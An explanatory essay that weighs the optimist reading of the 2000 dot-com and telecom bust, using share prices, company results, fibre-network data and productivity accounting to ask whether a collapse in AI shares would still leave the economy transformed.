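# The optimist reading of the dot-com bust: the internet transformed the economy anyway

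## The crash of 2000 and the case for optimism drawn from it

The dot-com bust was the fall in internet and technology shares that began in March 2000 and ended in October 2002. It wiped out about $5 trillion of market value and put many dot-coms, young companies that did most of their business through a website, out of business. But internet use kept growing, a few firms of the period became giants, and US productivity rose quickly for several more years. Many executives, investors and writers conclude that artificial intelligence will also transform the economy, even if AI shares collapse. Some go further and argue that a bubble is useful while it lasts because it pays for things that careful investors would refuse to fund. AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, so events may soon test the forecast about AI.

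### Boom and bust, 1995–2002

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the US exchange where most young technology companies listed, rose roughly sixfold between 1995 and its peak of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. The economist Carlota Perez (2009) showed in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* that technology shares quadrupled between 1997 and the peak, while the US market as a whole gained a little over 60%. Technology's share of the market's total value rose from 12% to 35% over the same period. At the peak, Nasdaq shares sold for more than 200 times annual earnings on average, while profits in the wider economy had barely moved since 1996.

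Telecommunications had its own boom at the same time. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates it from 1997 and traces it to changes in technology and regulation, which made forecasts of the market highly uncertain and led to bad errors. In the five years after Congress opened the industry to more competition in 1996, telecom companies put more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, into optical cable, switches and wireless networks. Capacity far exceeded demand. These network builders collapsed from 2000 onwards, in a telecom bust that overlapped with the dot-com bust. Dot-com losses fell mainly on shareholders, but telecom losses also hit lenders, and bondholders got back little more than a fifth of their money.

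By October 2002 the Nasdaq had fallen 78% from its peak. It did not close above that peak until April 2015, even without adjusting for inflation. The US economy was in recession from March to November 2001. The recession was mild in terms of output, but the economist Dean Baker points out in *Why the Bursting of the AI Bubble Would Be Good* that the country took four full years to regain the jobs it had lost, then the longest such stretch since the Great Depression.

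### Two versions of the argument

The optimists rarely set out their argument in steps. Spelled out, it goes something like this:

1. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect a company to make. The good that a technology does depends on how widely and how well people use it.
2. The two can come apart, since competition can destroy profits while customers go on gaining.
3. They did come apart after 2000, when shares collapsed and the internet went on changing how people and firms worked.
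4. AI resembles the internet in the respects that matter.
5. So a collapse in AI shares would not stop AI from transforming the economy.

That is the weaker version. The stronger version keeps all of it and adds:

6. The boom paid for networks and experiments that cautious investors would not have funded, or not for many years.
7. Those networks and lessons outlived the companies that paid for them, and they were worth more than the boom and the bust cost.
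8. So the bubble itself helped, and an AI bubble would help too.

A boom that fits steps 6 and 7 is a productive bubble: it loses investors money but leaves assets or knowledge of lasting use.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The economist Brad DeLong made the point soon after the crash, in a passage that the economics site Econlib (2003) quoted. DeLong argued that profit mainly signals whether an industry is too big or too small for its market. US airlines perpetually lose money, yet they provide a very valuable service. Dot-coms and telecom companies needed to shrink, but that had next to nothing to do with how useful their products would prove.

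The weaker version can be true while the stronger one is false, because the two need different evidence. What happened after the crash is enough to support the weaker version. The stronger version requires comparing the real history with one that nobody observed, in which the mania never took hold. Suppose that without the mania, patient investors would have built the same networks by 2005 instead of 2000. The internet would still have transformed the economy, so the weaker version would still be true. But the bubble would have contributed five years of earlier use rather than the networks themselves, and the idle cable, the lost jobs, and the loss of whatever else the money could have built might easily outweigh that benefit.

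Writers often slide from one version to the other. *Bubble or not, there's nothing artificial about the AI boom* (Albergotti, 2025) states the weaker version plainly: financial speculation has no bearing on the economic benefits that may follow. Albergotti's evidence is that research and development spending by US companies, $202 billion in 2000, dipped only slightly the next year and reached $735 billion in 2023. This is thin support, because the total covers every kind of company and could hold steady while internet firms cut back hard. A few lines later, Albergotti adds that the infrastructure from the boom turned out to be necessary, which is already half of the stronger version and needs its own defence.

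### The case that bubbles help

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, gave the popular form of that defence at a technology conference in Turin in October 2025. *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI's Sam Altman* (Paoli, 2025) reports that he accepted that AI was in a bubble but called it an industrial bubble rather than a financial one. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes him at greater length. He called a banking bubble like that of 2008 "just bad", because it leaves behind nothing that anyone wants. Investors in the biotechnology start-ups of the 1990s all lost money, in his telling, but the world got a couple of life-saving drugs. He also cited the optical fibre that bankrupt telecom companies left in the ground for others to use. On this view, investors in such periods fund good and bad ideas alike because they cannot tell which is which, and some waste is unavoidable when all the experiments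 are run at once.

Sorting bubbles by what they leave behind is sensible, but the telecom boom does not fit neatly into one category. The cable was an industrial asset, but the money was mostly debt, and its loss hurt creditors much as a banking bubble does. The existence of the drugs also does not show whether a bubble was needed to produce them.

Ben Thompson made a much fuller case in 2025 in *The Benefits of Bubbles*, published in Stratechery, his newsletter on the technology business. He considers it obvious that AI is in a bubble, because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had by then struck deals worth $1.4 trillion on reported revenue of $13 billion. He also thinks the bubble will almost certainly burst, with a recession and many bankruptcies. He sees two kinds of benefit. One is physical capacity, such as the fibre. The other, which he calls cognitive capacity, is the inventions that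 appear when many people work on related problems at the same time.

For the second kind, Thompson draws on *Boom*, a 2024 book by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber. They distinguish inflection bubbles, in which investors bet that the future will be meaningfully different from the past, from mean-reversion bubbles such as the subprime mortgage boom of the 2000s, in which they bet on small margins. They argue that an inflection bubble is useful because it coordinates investment without a central plan. An online shop is a poor business if few people have internet access, and access is hard to sell if there is little to do online. When investors fund access providers, search engines, shops and advertising-supported sites at the same time, each business makes the others a safer investment.

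Thompson gives two examples. In 1999 Microsoft, then fighting Netscape for control of the web browser, added a feature that let a page update without reloading. That small change made it practical to do real work in a browser and eventually weakened Microsoft's hold on software. Start-ups, meanwhile, were spending a huge share of their venture capital on servers from Sun Microsystems. These were so expensive that the busiest sites switched to free software on ordinary PC hardware, and much of the later internet ran on that cheaper combination.

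The claim that these inventions arrived in a burst is easier to accept than the claim that speculators' money caused it. Microsoft was very profitable and could pay for its browser out of earnings. It acted out of fear of a competitor, though that competitor had raised money in one of the boom's first big share offerings. Thompson also offers a case where no bubble formed. Since late 2020, Meta's virtual-reality division has had revenue of $10.8 billion and costs of $83.2 billion, with little to show for it, and Thompson wonders whether a crowd of start-ups would have got further. Perhaps they would have, but the same figures would also fit a technology that was not ready, which more speculation would not have fixed.

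### Perez's sequence, and its missing half

Thompson's argument, like much of the talk about productive bubbles, draws on Perez's theory. Perez holds that market economies absorb each technological revolution in two halves. In the installation period, which lasts two or three decades, financiers back the new industries, old ones struggle to survive, and excitement builds into a bubble. After the bubble collapses and governments rewrite the rules for finance, a deployment period follows, in which the technology spreads through the whole economy and growth is steadier. Perez finds this pattern in five technological revolutions.

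| Revolution, and its starting date | Bubble | Collapse | Deployment period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisation and water transport, 1771 | Canal mania | 1793 | Great British Leap |
| Steam and railways, 1829 | Railway mania | 1847 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering, 1875 | Several, in infrastructure for world trade | 1890–93 | Belle Époque, Progressive Era |
| Cars, oil and petrochemicals, 1908 | Roaring Twenties | 1929 | Post-war boom |
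| Information and digital communications, 1971 | Internet mania, then the financial boom of the 2000s | 2000 and 2007–08 | Still to come when Perez wrote in 2009 |

She argues that bubbles fund infrastructure that investors would otherwise avoid. A canal, railway or data network is of little use until it reaches nearly everywhere, so it needs a great deal of money at the start and earns a return only slowly. This puts off investors who are waiting for dividends. During a bubble, investors instead buy shares to resell within months at a higher price, so the long wait for profits no longer deters them. At the peak of the British railway mania in 1847, railways absorbed about 7% of national income.

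Optimists tend to leave out that, in Perez's account, the good years follow the crash only if the state can restrain finance and return control of investment to companies that produce things. After 2000 the state did not do so. The losses stayed largely within the Nasdaq, and central bankers shortened an already brief recession with low interest rates. In response to scandals such as the fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress tightened rules for company managers but not for banks. Finance went straight into a second boom, which ended in 2008.

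Perez has moved the turning point accordingly. Her 2002 book placed it at the dot-com crash, but by 2019, according to an earlier Stratechery article, she was likening the present to the 1930s, with the golden age not yet begun. Perez (2012) had already argued in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* that free markets alone cannot bring about a golden age. Interviewed by Lebdioui (2025) in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, she still called lightly regulated finance indispensable for trying out a new technology. She also complained that governments had met both crashes with "free money to continue the casino", and said that the wait for the golden age had now broken all records.

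So the theorist whom optimists cite most believes that the 2000 crash had only part of the effect that such crashes have in her theory. The theory supports step 6 of the argument but gives little support to the idea that prosperity automatically follows a crash. It is also hard to test, because there are only five cases, each with its own peculiarities, and because a turning point that can last from 2000 to 2025 or beyond is compatible with almost any course of events.

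### The case that the bubble did harm

Baker argues that share prices direct investment, and that in a bubble they direct it to the wrong places. *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026), written as AI shares were tumbling in November, compares the effect to that of dogmatic central planners pouring funds into antiquated factories, except that irrational investors do the misdirecting. In the 1990s, investors mispriced much more than internet companies. Baker notes in *Will Gravity Pull Down the AI Bubble?* that Ford's shares more than tripled between 1996 and 2000 and then fell by over 70%.

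In *The AI Bubble and Counterfeit Money*, Baker compares a bubble to a forger whose notes nobody can detect. While the forger and friends spend freely, shops are busy and people find work. But the notes add nothing to what the country can produce. They give their owners a larger claim on it, bid up prices for everyone else, and draw workers into serving that spending. In the AI boom, Baker says, data centres have pushed up electricity prices, and the people building them might otherwise be building houses. He wants a bubble to burst as early as possible because each further year misdirects more money and makes the eventual correction more painful. He expects a recession when it bursts, but thinks the slump would leave room for lower interest rates and public spending that help ordinary workers, if politicians choose to use it. He concedes that they did not do enough after 2000 and 2007.

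None of this contradicts the weaker version. Baker disputes the claim that the bubble was worth having, and his argument is strongest when workers and capital are fully employed. If they would otherwise have been idle, society loses little from a foolish project, an objection that Econlib raised in 2003. But few were idle in the late 1990s, and US unemployment was about 4% in 2000, so most of the labor and capital that went into surplus cable and doomed websites was diverted from other uses.

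Some observers at the time went further than Baker and argued that the internet's gains came despite the bubble. D. Quinn Mills, a professor at Harvard Business School, told an interviewer that without the bubble the 1990s economy would have grown better and avoided the recession that followed. Stephen Roach, then at Morgan Stanley, blamed the bubble for a glut of equipment that threatened to drag prices down. O'Reilly's *Do We Want Another Bubble?*, a section of Mills's book on the crash, challenges the claim that the surviving internet firms were worth more than venture capitalists had put in. The gain becomes doubtful once the public's losses on new share issues are included. These are judgements rather than measurements, and the survivors have since grown enormously, but their value cannot show what the lost money would have achieved elsewhere.

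In Frontline's *The Bubble's Real Costs, the Internet's Real Value*, a set of interviews from soon after the crash, the journalist James Fallows described inventors who had a small, safe jet at about a tenth of the usual price. They struggled badly to raise capital in the late 1990s because venture capitalists wanted internet start-ups. Investors then turned against internet companies, and sound ideas lost their funding along with the silly ones. Fallows doubted that the bubble had done much lasting harm by drawing capital away from other inventions, and thought that the over-reaction after the crash could be almost as harmful as the bubble.

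Others in the same discussion thought the money was well spent. The writer Steven Johnson called the boom a giant public-awareness campaign for the web, paid for by venture capitalists, and doubted that his 89-year-old grandmother would have been using email without it. Michael Mandel, chief economist at *BusinessWeek*, praised the rapid experimentation that easy capital allowed. But people can draw the wrong lessons from a bubble. One of Mandel's main lessons was that selling goods online had mostly failed, and Amazon's later success showed that this conclusion was premature.

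### What divides them

Much of this dispute is about whether the bubble was necessary for what survived it. If other investors would have built the networks and tried the ideas a little later, the weaker version of the optimist case still holds, but the stronger one fails. Settling the question would require knowing which of the boom's assets people later used and how soon someone else would have supplied them.

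The two sides also need to know how large the gains were and how long they lasted. Even the weaker version of the optimist case could be wrong, since a technology can spread everywhere and still add only modestly to output. In the Frontline discussion, the economist Robert Shiller doubted that the gains could be measured precisely. Two economic historians tried in the 1960s to estimate how much railways had raised US output in the 19th century. Robert Fogel concluded that it was less than 5% and Albert Fishlow more than 15%, and nobody has resolved the difference.

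Both versions depend on step 4, the claim that AI resembles the internet in the respects that matter. Bezos thinks it does, because AI can improve every kind of business. Thompson is less sure about the physical infrastructure, since AI chips go out of date within about five years and optical cable does not. Perez counts AI as the latest addition to the information revolution that began in 1971. If that is right, a crash in AI shares would be one more collapse late in an old cycle, and the sequence of installation, crash and deployment would give no particular reason to expect a golden age after it.

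## The companies and networks that outlasted the crash

Amazon is the usual example of a company whose shares collapsed while its business grew. Its annual reports for 1999 to 2003 show both trends.

| Year | Sales | Net profit or loss | Highest share price | Lowest share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $1.64bn | –$720m | $113.00 | $41.00 |
| 2000 | $2.76bn | –$1,411m | $91.50 | $14.88 |
| 2001 | $3.12bn | –$567m | $21.88 | $5.97 |
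| 2002 | $3.93bn | –$149m | $25.00 | $9.03 |
| 2003 | $5.26bn | +$35m | $61.15 | $18.55 |

Amazon's share price fell 95%, from a high of $113.00 in the last quarter of 1999 (Amazon, 2000) to a low of $5.97 that the company reported for the third quarter of 2001. Its annual sales nearly doubled from 1999 to 2001. In his letter to shareholders for 2000, which began with the word "Ouch", Jeff Bezos argued that the company was stronger than it had ever been.

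Amazon survived the crash, but its sales growth fell from 68% in 2000 to 13% in 2001, partly because the economy was weak. It reported its first annual profit in 2003, though it told shareholders that it would have had a small loss without a change in how it accounted for currency movements.

Amazon also survived the bust partly on money it had raised in the boom. It sold a large amount of euro-denominated bonds in February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked, and its long-term debt rose by about $660 million that year. In July 2001 the internet provider AOL invested another $100 million, as Amazon (2001) announced with its quarterly results. Amazon ended 2001 with $997 million in cash and securities. Without those two sums it would have had about $240 million, which is not much for a retailer that had just lost $567 million, even though most of that loss was not cash. Perhaps Amazon would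 have cut costs sooner or found other lenders, but the bubble's easy money may have kept a valuable company alive.

Google was private throughout the crash, so it had no public share price to collapse, and it did not list until August 2004. Google's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004), filed for that share sale, shows net revenue of $220,000 in 1999, $19 million in 2000, $86 million in 2001, $348 million in 2002 and $962 million in 2003. Google made its first profit in 2001, soon after it introduced a self-service system for buying advertisements next to search results. CNN/Money (2004) reported that by the time Google filed to list, internet shares were generating excitement not seen since eBay's flotation in 1998.

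Google's growth is good evidence for the weaker version of the optimist case, since advertisers were moving to the web while investors were leaving it. It supports the stronger version less, because the preferred shares on Google's books, the form in which venture investors usually hold their stakes, came to only about $44 million. A company that needed so little money and turned a profit within three years could probably have found backers in a calmer market.

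### How many dot-coms survived

Amazon and Google are winners picked with hindsight. In *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) started instead from 1,142 pitches that entrepreneurs had sent to a single US venture capital fund, most of which went unfunded. They excluded businesses that did not depend on the internet and those that never had a website with something to sell. Of the remaining 788 firms, 48% were still offering their service in 2004, either independently or under a new owner.

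Dot-com firms survived at a much higher rate than most people remember. From 2000 to 2004, between 6% and 19% of the firms in the sample closed each year, similar to the rate among American carmakers in the 1900s and television makers in the early 1950s. Another 205 internet ventures in the sample never opened for business, and counting them as failures lowers the survival rate to about 38%. A separate count of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for business customers, in an article reposted by CIO Index, found 55% still active two years after the Nasdaq hit bottom.

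A company could survive without earning its investors a return. Goldfarb and colleagues found that firms with venture capital were no more likely to survive than firms without it. They also cite Hendershott's earlier calculation that a dollar of venture capital invested in dot-coms between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Nearly all of that gain came from a few investments made between 1995 and 1997, before the mania peaked.

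Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the view that bubbles fund experiments, because it implies that the boom produced too few start-ups. Venture capitalists had come to believe that an internet company must "get big fast", so they put large sums into a few firms and discouraged smaller rivals from entering the same markets. When that strategy failed, investors stopped funding good and bad projects alike. New commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001.

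The evidence for that last step is indirect, because high survival might mean that firms faced little competition or that a small website costs very little to keep running. The grocery business does fit the theory. Webvan followed the boom's favourite strategy, spending heavily to be first in online groceries, and went bankrupt in 2001. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, published in strategy+business, contrasts it with FreshDirect, which built a similar service slowly from a single site in Queens and survived.

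### How the fibre glut came about

The crash also left behind the fibre-optic cable that Bezos cites. Its story begins with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which let local telephone, long-distance and cable companies into one another's markets. Long-distance service was already competitive, but the Act gave new carriers hope of reaching customers without depending on a local monopoly. At the start of the 1990s, four companies owned nearly all of the national fibre in the United States. By 2001 the country had 19 national fibre networks, according to *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2004).

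Builders also relied on forecasts that were badly wrong. WorldCom, which ran one of the largest internet networks, spread the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratories, and his colleague Kerry Coffman checked this against what traffic data they could find. Traffic had grown about that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but after that it doubled only about once a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows nearly 2,000-fold, compared with eightfold if it doubles every year.

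Even a builder with a sensible forecast would have laid more fibre than it needed. Most of the expense of a route is in getting permission to cross the land, digging the trench and burying the conduit. Adding strands while the trench is open costs little, but digging again later costs a great deal. Carriers therefore laid cables with many strands, often with empty conduits alongside, and left most of the fibre dark. A carrier "lights" a strand by adding lasers and switches at its ends, and can delay that expense until customers appear.

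In the mid-1990s, a typical long-distance fibre strand carried a single beam of laser light and about 2.5 gigabits of data per second. Engineers then learned to send many colours of light down the same strand, each carrying its own data, and by about 2001 the best commercial systems could carry roughly a terabit per second, 400 times as much. One strand could now carry as much data as hundreds had before, so demand for unlit strands fell further.

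With so much capacity, prices collapsed. Carrying more data over a finished network costs almost nothing, so rival carriers with empty cables kept undercutting one another, and the resulting prices could not cover the interest on their debt. WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, the largest US bankruptcy until Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Most of the newer carriers failed too, but AT&T, Sprint, Qwest and Level 3 all avoided bankruptcy, so Hogendorn overstates the damage in writing that almost all of the national networks were in bankruptcy that year. Also in July 2002, Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, told a Senate committee that the industry had shed almost 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion of market value.

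The claim that only 2.7% of the fibre was in use by 2002, often used to illustrate the glut, cannot be traced to a published count. Writers who give a source usually credit the research firm TeleGeography, via a September 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article, without explaining which cables were included. The figure is also a poor measure of waste, because the expensive mistake was digging a second or third trench where one would have been enough. A carrier that lit only two of the hundred strands in a cable may still have made a sound decision, since the other 98 added little to the cost.

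Some of the dark fibre was eventually used. A group of American universities leased strands from 2003 for a national research network called National LambdaRail, and by 2005 Google was advertising for someone to negotiate dark fibre contracts. Buried fibre lasts for decades, so it was still usable years after it was laid.

### Whether the glut made broadband cheap

In the popular story, bankrupt carriers' cables also gave Americans cheap broadband, which made online video and cloud computing possible. The two series below are a first test of that claim. The prices are for internet transit, the wholesale service that connects a provider to the rest of the internet. William Norton, a co-founder of the data-centre company Equinix, gathered them from network operators, and they are informal averages rather than official statistics. The adoption figures come from Pew Research Center surveys.

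| Year | Wholesale transit, per megabit per second per month | US adults with broadband at home |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $675 | 3% |
| 2002 | $200 | 11% |
| 2004 | $90 | 24% |
| 2006 | $50 | 42% |
| 2008 | $12 | 55% |
| 2010 | $5 | 66% |

Wholesale prices fell by more than 99% in the decade when broadband went from rare to normal, but the timing of the fall weakens the support it gives the optimists. Prices fell by about 36% a year between 2000 and 2005, when the glut was at its worst, and by about 42% a year over the next five years, when traffic was filling the spare capacity. If bankrupt carriers' cables had been the main cause, the decline should have slowed as the surplus shrank. Steadily better equipment explains the pattern more easily, though carriers could use that equipment on the leftover fibre.

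Cheap transit helped the companies that sold broadband. A provider that needed 20 kilobits per second for each subscriber at the busiest time of day, a plausible figure for the early 2000s, would have paid $13.50 per subscriber per month for transit at 2000 prices and $1.80 at 2004 prices. That was a substantial saving on a service that sold for around $40. But most of the saving had come by the middle of the decade, and households gained little from later declines in transit prices. Pew found that the average monthly broadband bill rose from $34.50 in 2008 to $39 in 2009, while transit kept getting cheaper.

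Home internet bills stayed high because the main obstacle was the last mile, the stretch between the network and the house. The companies that overbuilt long-distance cable between cities mostly did not build there. Cable television companies refitted their networks to carry data in both directions, and telephone companies added new electronics to their existing copper wires. According to FCC figures, the country had about 28 million high-speed lines at the end of 2003, including about 16 million from cable and 9 million over telephone lines. Most homes had a choice of two suppliers at best, so there was no price war like the one between long-distance carriers.

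Cable companies also used the boom's easy credit to upgrade their last-mile networks, and one of the largest, Adelphia, went bankrupt in 2002 amid a fraud scandal. But these companies had millions of paying subscribers, whose fees could support loans, and an obvious new service to sell them. They would very likely have upgraded their networks in a calmer market too, though perhaps more slowly.

### Whether anyone needed the bubble

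Hogendorn offers the most careful test of whether the long-distance networks were excessive. Many carriers' maps included routes they had not built. They leased fiber strands or conduit space from a rival, typically for 20 years, or swapped access to one of their own routes for access to one of the rival's. A single trench could therefore appear in several companies' networks. Hogendorn used annual reports, press releases and network maps to separate the routes each carrier owned from those it shared.

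| Year | Route miles, counting leases and swaps | Route miles owned | Telecom revenue per owned mile (1990 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 82,647 | 82,647 | 100 |
| 1996 | 104,444 | 100,943 | 108 |
| 1999 | 281,023 | 174,575 | 75 |
| 2001 | 396,125 | 210,516 | 66 |

Between 1996 and 2001 the networks appeared to grow by 292,000 miles, but only about 110,000 of those were new miles that a carrier owned. Global Crossing's 20,000-mile US network and XO's 16,000-mile one included no owned routes. Hogendorn concludes that the leasing and swapping were excessive, but not the physical building. The leasing also explains why the bust differed from those of the 19th-century railways. A bankrupt railway still had its track, so it came back with less debt and went on competing. A fibre carrier that only leased could vanish. EPIK, for example, shrank from 11,500 route miles to 1,244 in a single year.

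The conclusion is probably too favourable to the builders. In Hogendorn's own index, revenue per owned mile fell by almost 40% between 1996 and 2001, and that understates the problem for long-distance carriers because the revenue includes local and mobile telephone service. The count also leaves out regional and city networks, which contained most of the fibre in the United States and where duplication was obvious. Gerena reports in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that companies in Washington repeatedly dug trenches along the same streets until the mayor imposed a moratorium.

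If Hogendorn is even roughly right, though, the boom wasted less than its critics claim and left less behind than optimists claim, because much of the apparent overbuilding consisted of several companies selling space in the same cable. The network that remained did come largely from newcomers. AT&T, Sprint and the companies that became MCI WorldCom accounted for only about a seventh of the owned miles added after 1996. The rest belonged to carriers such as Qwest, Level 3 and Williams, which had expanded with money from the boom.

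Hogendorn does not estimate what slower building would have delivered, but rough arithmetic gives an idea. Better optics raised the capacity of a fibre strand about 400-fold, and traffic that doubles every year takes between eight and nine years to grow that much. New equipment on the routes that existed at the end of 1996 could therefore, in principle, have carried the growth in traffic until about 2005, although some older fibre could not take the newest equipment and some places had no good route. By 2005, broadband had reached nearly a third of American adults, and a cautious investor would have had years of evidence of actual demand.

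The arithmetic does not account for price. In 1996 the long-distance market was about as concentrated as one with four equal competitors. By 2001 it resembled a market with eight, measured by owned miles, or 15 if leases and swaps are included. Four carriers facing little competition might have charged far more for capacity, even with plenty of it, and traffic might then have grown more slowly. The bubble's most believable contribution is therefore several years of fierce competition, which even the excessive leases and swaps helped create. That competition had some value, but it is a much smaller contribution than the internet's infrastructure, and regulators might have achieved some of it at lower cost by requiring the established carriers to lease out their dark fibre.

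## What the productivity figures show

Surviving companies and cheap network capacity make a country richer only if they help people produce more. Economists usually judge this by labour productivity, or output per hour worked. In the United States it grew by only about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s and stayed fast for several years after the crash. This is the optimists' best economic evidence, but its strength depends on where the extra growth came from.

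### Splitting growth into its sources

Growth accounting is a method for tracing growth in output per hour to its sources. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, use five of them:

Growth in output per hour = (a × growth in computing capital per hour) + (b × growth in other capital per hour) + (c × growth in labour quality) + (d × growth in total factor productivity in the industries that make information technology) + (e × growth in total factor productivity everywhere else)

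Information technology (IT) here means computers, software and communications equipment. Computing capital is the stock of IT in use. The weights a, b and c are the shares of income that go to computing capital, other capital and labour. If computing capital earns 5% of income, and the amount per hour of work grows by 20% a year, it adds one percentage point to productivity growth (0.05 × 20). Labour quality rises when the workforce becomes better educated or more experienced.

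Total factor productivity is the growth in output that more or better labour and capital do not explain. Its weights, d and e, are shares of total output. Jorgenson and colleagues estimate it for IT makers from prices, reasoning that an industry whose prices fall unusually fast must be getting more efficient. They assign the rest to the other parts of the economy. This remainder can therefore reflect new inventions, better management, busier factories and errors in the data.

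Their results for the US private economy, in percentage points a year, are as follows.

| Source of growth | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capital per hour | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| Other capital per hour | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Labour quality | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Total factor productivity, IT makers | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Total factor productivity, everyone else | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
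| **Growth in output per hour** | **1.49** | **2.70** | **3.09** |
| Share due to making and using IT | 43% | 59% | 33% |

The last column supports the optimist reading. Productivity grew faster in the five years after the Nasdaq's peak, which included a recession, than in the five years before it. *The Sources of the Second Surge of U.S. Productivity* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2006) reports that output per hour was 11.6% higher three years after that recession began than at its start. The average gain after the recessions of 1973 to 2000 was 4.6%.

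Productivity growth also continued after technology spending fell. Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* reports that business investment in IT, adjusted for falling prices, grew by about 24% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell by nearly 11% in 2001. Even so, firms bought 30% more IT in 2002 than in 1999, so they were still adding to what they had. By 2005, output per hour was about 15% higher than it would have been at the 1973–95 growth rate.

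### A computer boom before an internet boom

The timing makes it hard to credit the internet for the rise in productivity growth, which sped up around 1995. Even in 2000, only 3% of American adults had broadband at home. In the mid-1990s, chip manufacturers began bringing out new generations every two years instead of every three, prices fell faster, and firms replaced other equipment and labour with computers. Making and using IT accounted for almost 80% of the increase in productivity growth between 1973–95 and 1995–2000. The internet gave firms one more reason to buy computers, but these figures cannot separate its effect from that of spreadsheets and payroll software.

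Cheap chips also weaken the stronger optimist claim that the bubble itself paid for progress. Doms compared actual IT investment with the predictions of a Federal Reserve model, in which firms buy more equipment as it becomes cheaper to own. From 1994 to 1998, investment grew by 25.2% a year, close to the predicted 24.4%. A large gap opened only in 1999, when investment grew by 20.5% against a predicted 14.7%. Doms traces much of the excess to telecom carriers and dot-coms. Most of the computing boom would therefore probably have happened without a mania. However, the model takes falling prices as given, and the rush of orders may have helped lower them.

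After 2000, IT's contribution to productivity growth fell from about 1.6 percentage points a year to 1.0. That was still large for a sector that made up less than 5% of the economy, but it explains only about a quarter of the difference in productivity growth between 1973–95 and 2000–05. Over the whole decade, making and using IT directly accounts for just under half of the extra 15%.

Part of the remaining productivity growth came from a fall in hours worked. The contribution of other capital per hour nearly doubled after 2000, although firms were not investing more in buildings and machines. Hours had grown by about 2% a year in the late 1990s, then fell slightly during the long jobs slump that Baker describes, so there was more equipment for each hour worked. Total output grew by 2.9% a year, down from 4.8%.

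### Why productivity kept growing after the bust

That leaves the jump in total factor productivity outside the IT industries, which economists explain in two main ways.

One explanation is that firms were collecting delayed returns on the technology they had bought. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, sets out a model he built with Susanto Basu, Nicholas Oulton and Sylaja Srinivasan. Suppose a retailer installs a new stock-control system in 1998, and its staff spend months redesigning warehouses and learning the software. Official statistics count their hours but don't count the redesigned warehouses as output, so the retailer looks less productive than it is. Once the project ends, the staff return to work whose output is counted, and measured productivity jumps.

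*Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) used this model to add the missing investment back into the figures for businesses outside farming. The official data showed productivity growth rising from 2.5% a year in 1995–2000 to 2.9% in 2000–06. With the missing investment included, growth was just under 3% in the boom years, higher than the official figure, and slowed to 2.4% after the crash.

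This supports the optimists in one respect, because it means that what firms learned in the boom outlasted it. But it also suggests that the bust did some harm. Investment in reorganisation had grown by 12% a year in the late 1990s and then shrank by almost 5% a year, which left less to support later growth. These figures should be treated with caution, since Oliner and colleagues inferred spending on reorganisation from spending on IT, so a slump in IT spending almost guarantees a slump in their estimate. A separate estimate that does not rely on that link shows a sharp slowdown after 2000 but no outright fall.

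The other explanation is cost-cutting. The economist Robert Gordon attributed the unusual growth of the early 2000s to "savage cost cutting and layoffs" by firms whose profits had collapsed. Oliner and colleagues tested this idea on 60 industries by measuring how far profits fell as a share of each industry's output between 1997 and 2001. Over the next three years, hours grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly in the half of industries where profits had fallen most than in the other half, and output per hour grew about 3 points faster. The link between falling profits and output was much weaker, so most of the gain came from using less labour. The same test on the recession of the early 1990s found almost no link, which suggests that firms behaved differently in the early 2000s.

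Oliner and colleagues found that productivity growth sped up more in the industries that relied most on IT in 1995 than in others over the following decade, but reliance on IT in 2000 did not predict where it would speed up next. This is not what one would expect if the returns on technology had merely been delayed, since the heaviest users of IT should then have improved most after 2000. Fernald, using later data and total factor productivity instead of output per hour, found nearly the opposite pattern, with heavy users of IT improving only modestly in the late 1990s and then markedly between 2000 and 2004.

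Measurement explains some of this disagreement. Even in the figures of Oliner and colleagues, the contribution of heavy IT users rises after 2000 if output excludes the goods and services that an industry buys from others, and falls if it includes them. Both explanations are probably partly right. Cost-cutting fits the fall in hours, and delayed returns fit the burst that Fernald found among firms that used a lot of IT. Optimists would prefer delayed returns, since layoffs forced by a crash are little evidence that the internet transformed the economy. Under either explanation, the second surge was temporary, because a firm can lay off surplus staff only once, and the gains from a reorganisation run out unless the firm keeps investing in new ones.

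### The end of the surge

The surge ended around 2004. Statistical tests mostly place the end between late 2003 and early 2006, and all place it before the financial crisis. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (Murray, 2017) puts growth in business output per hour at 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% from 2004 to 2015. Manufacturing, wholesale trade and retail trade accounted for about 80% of the slowdown.

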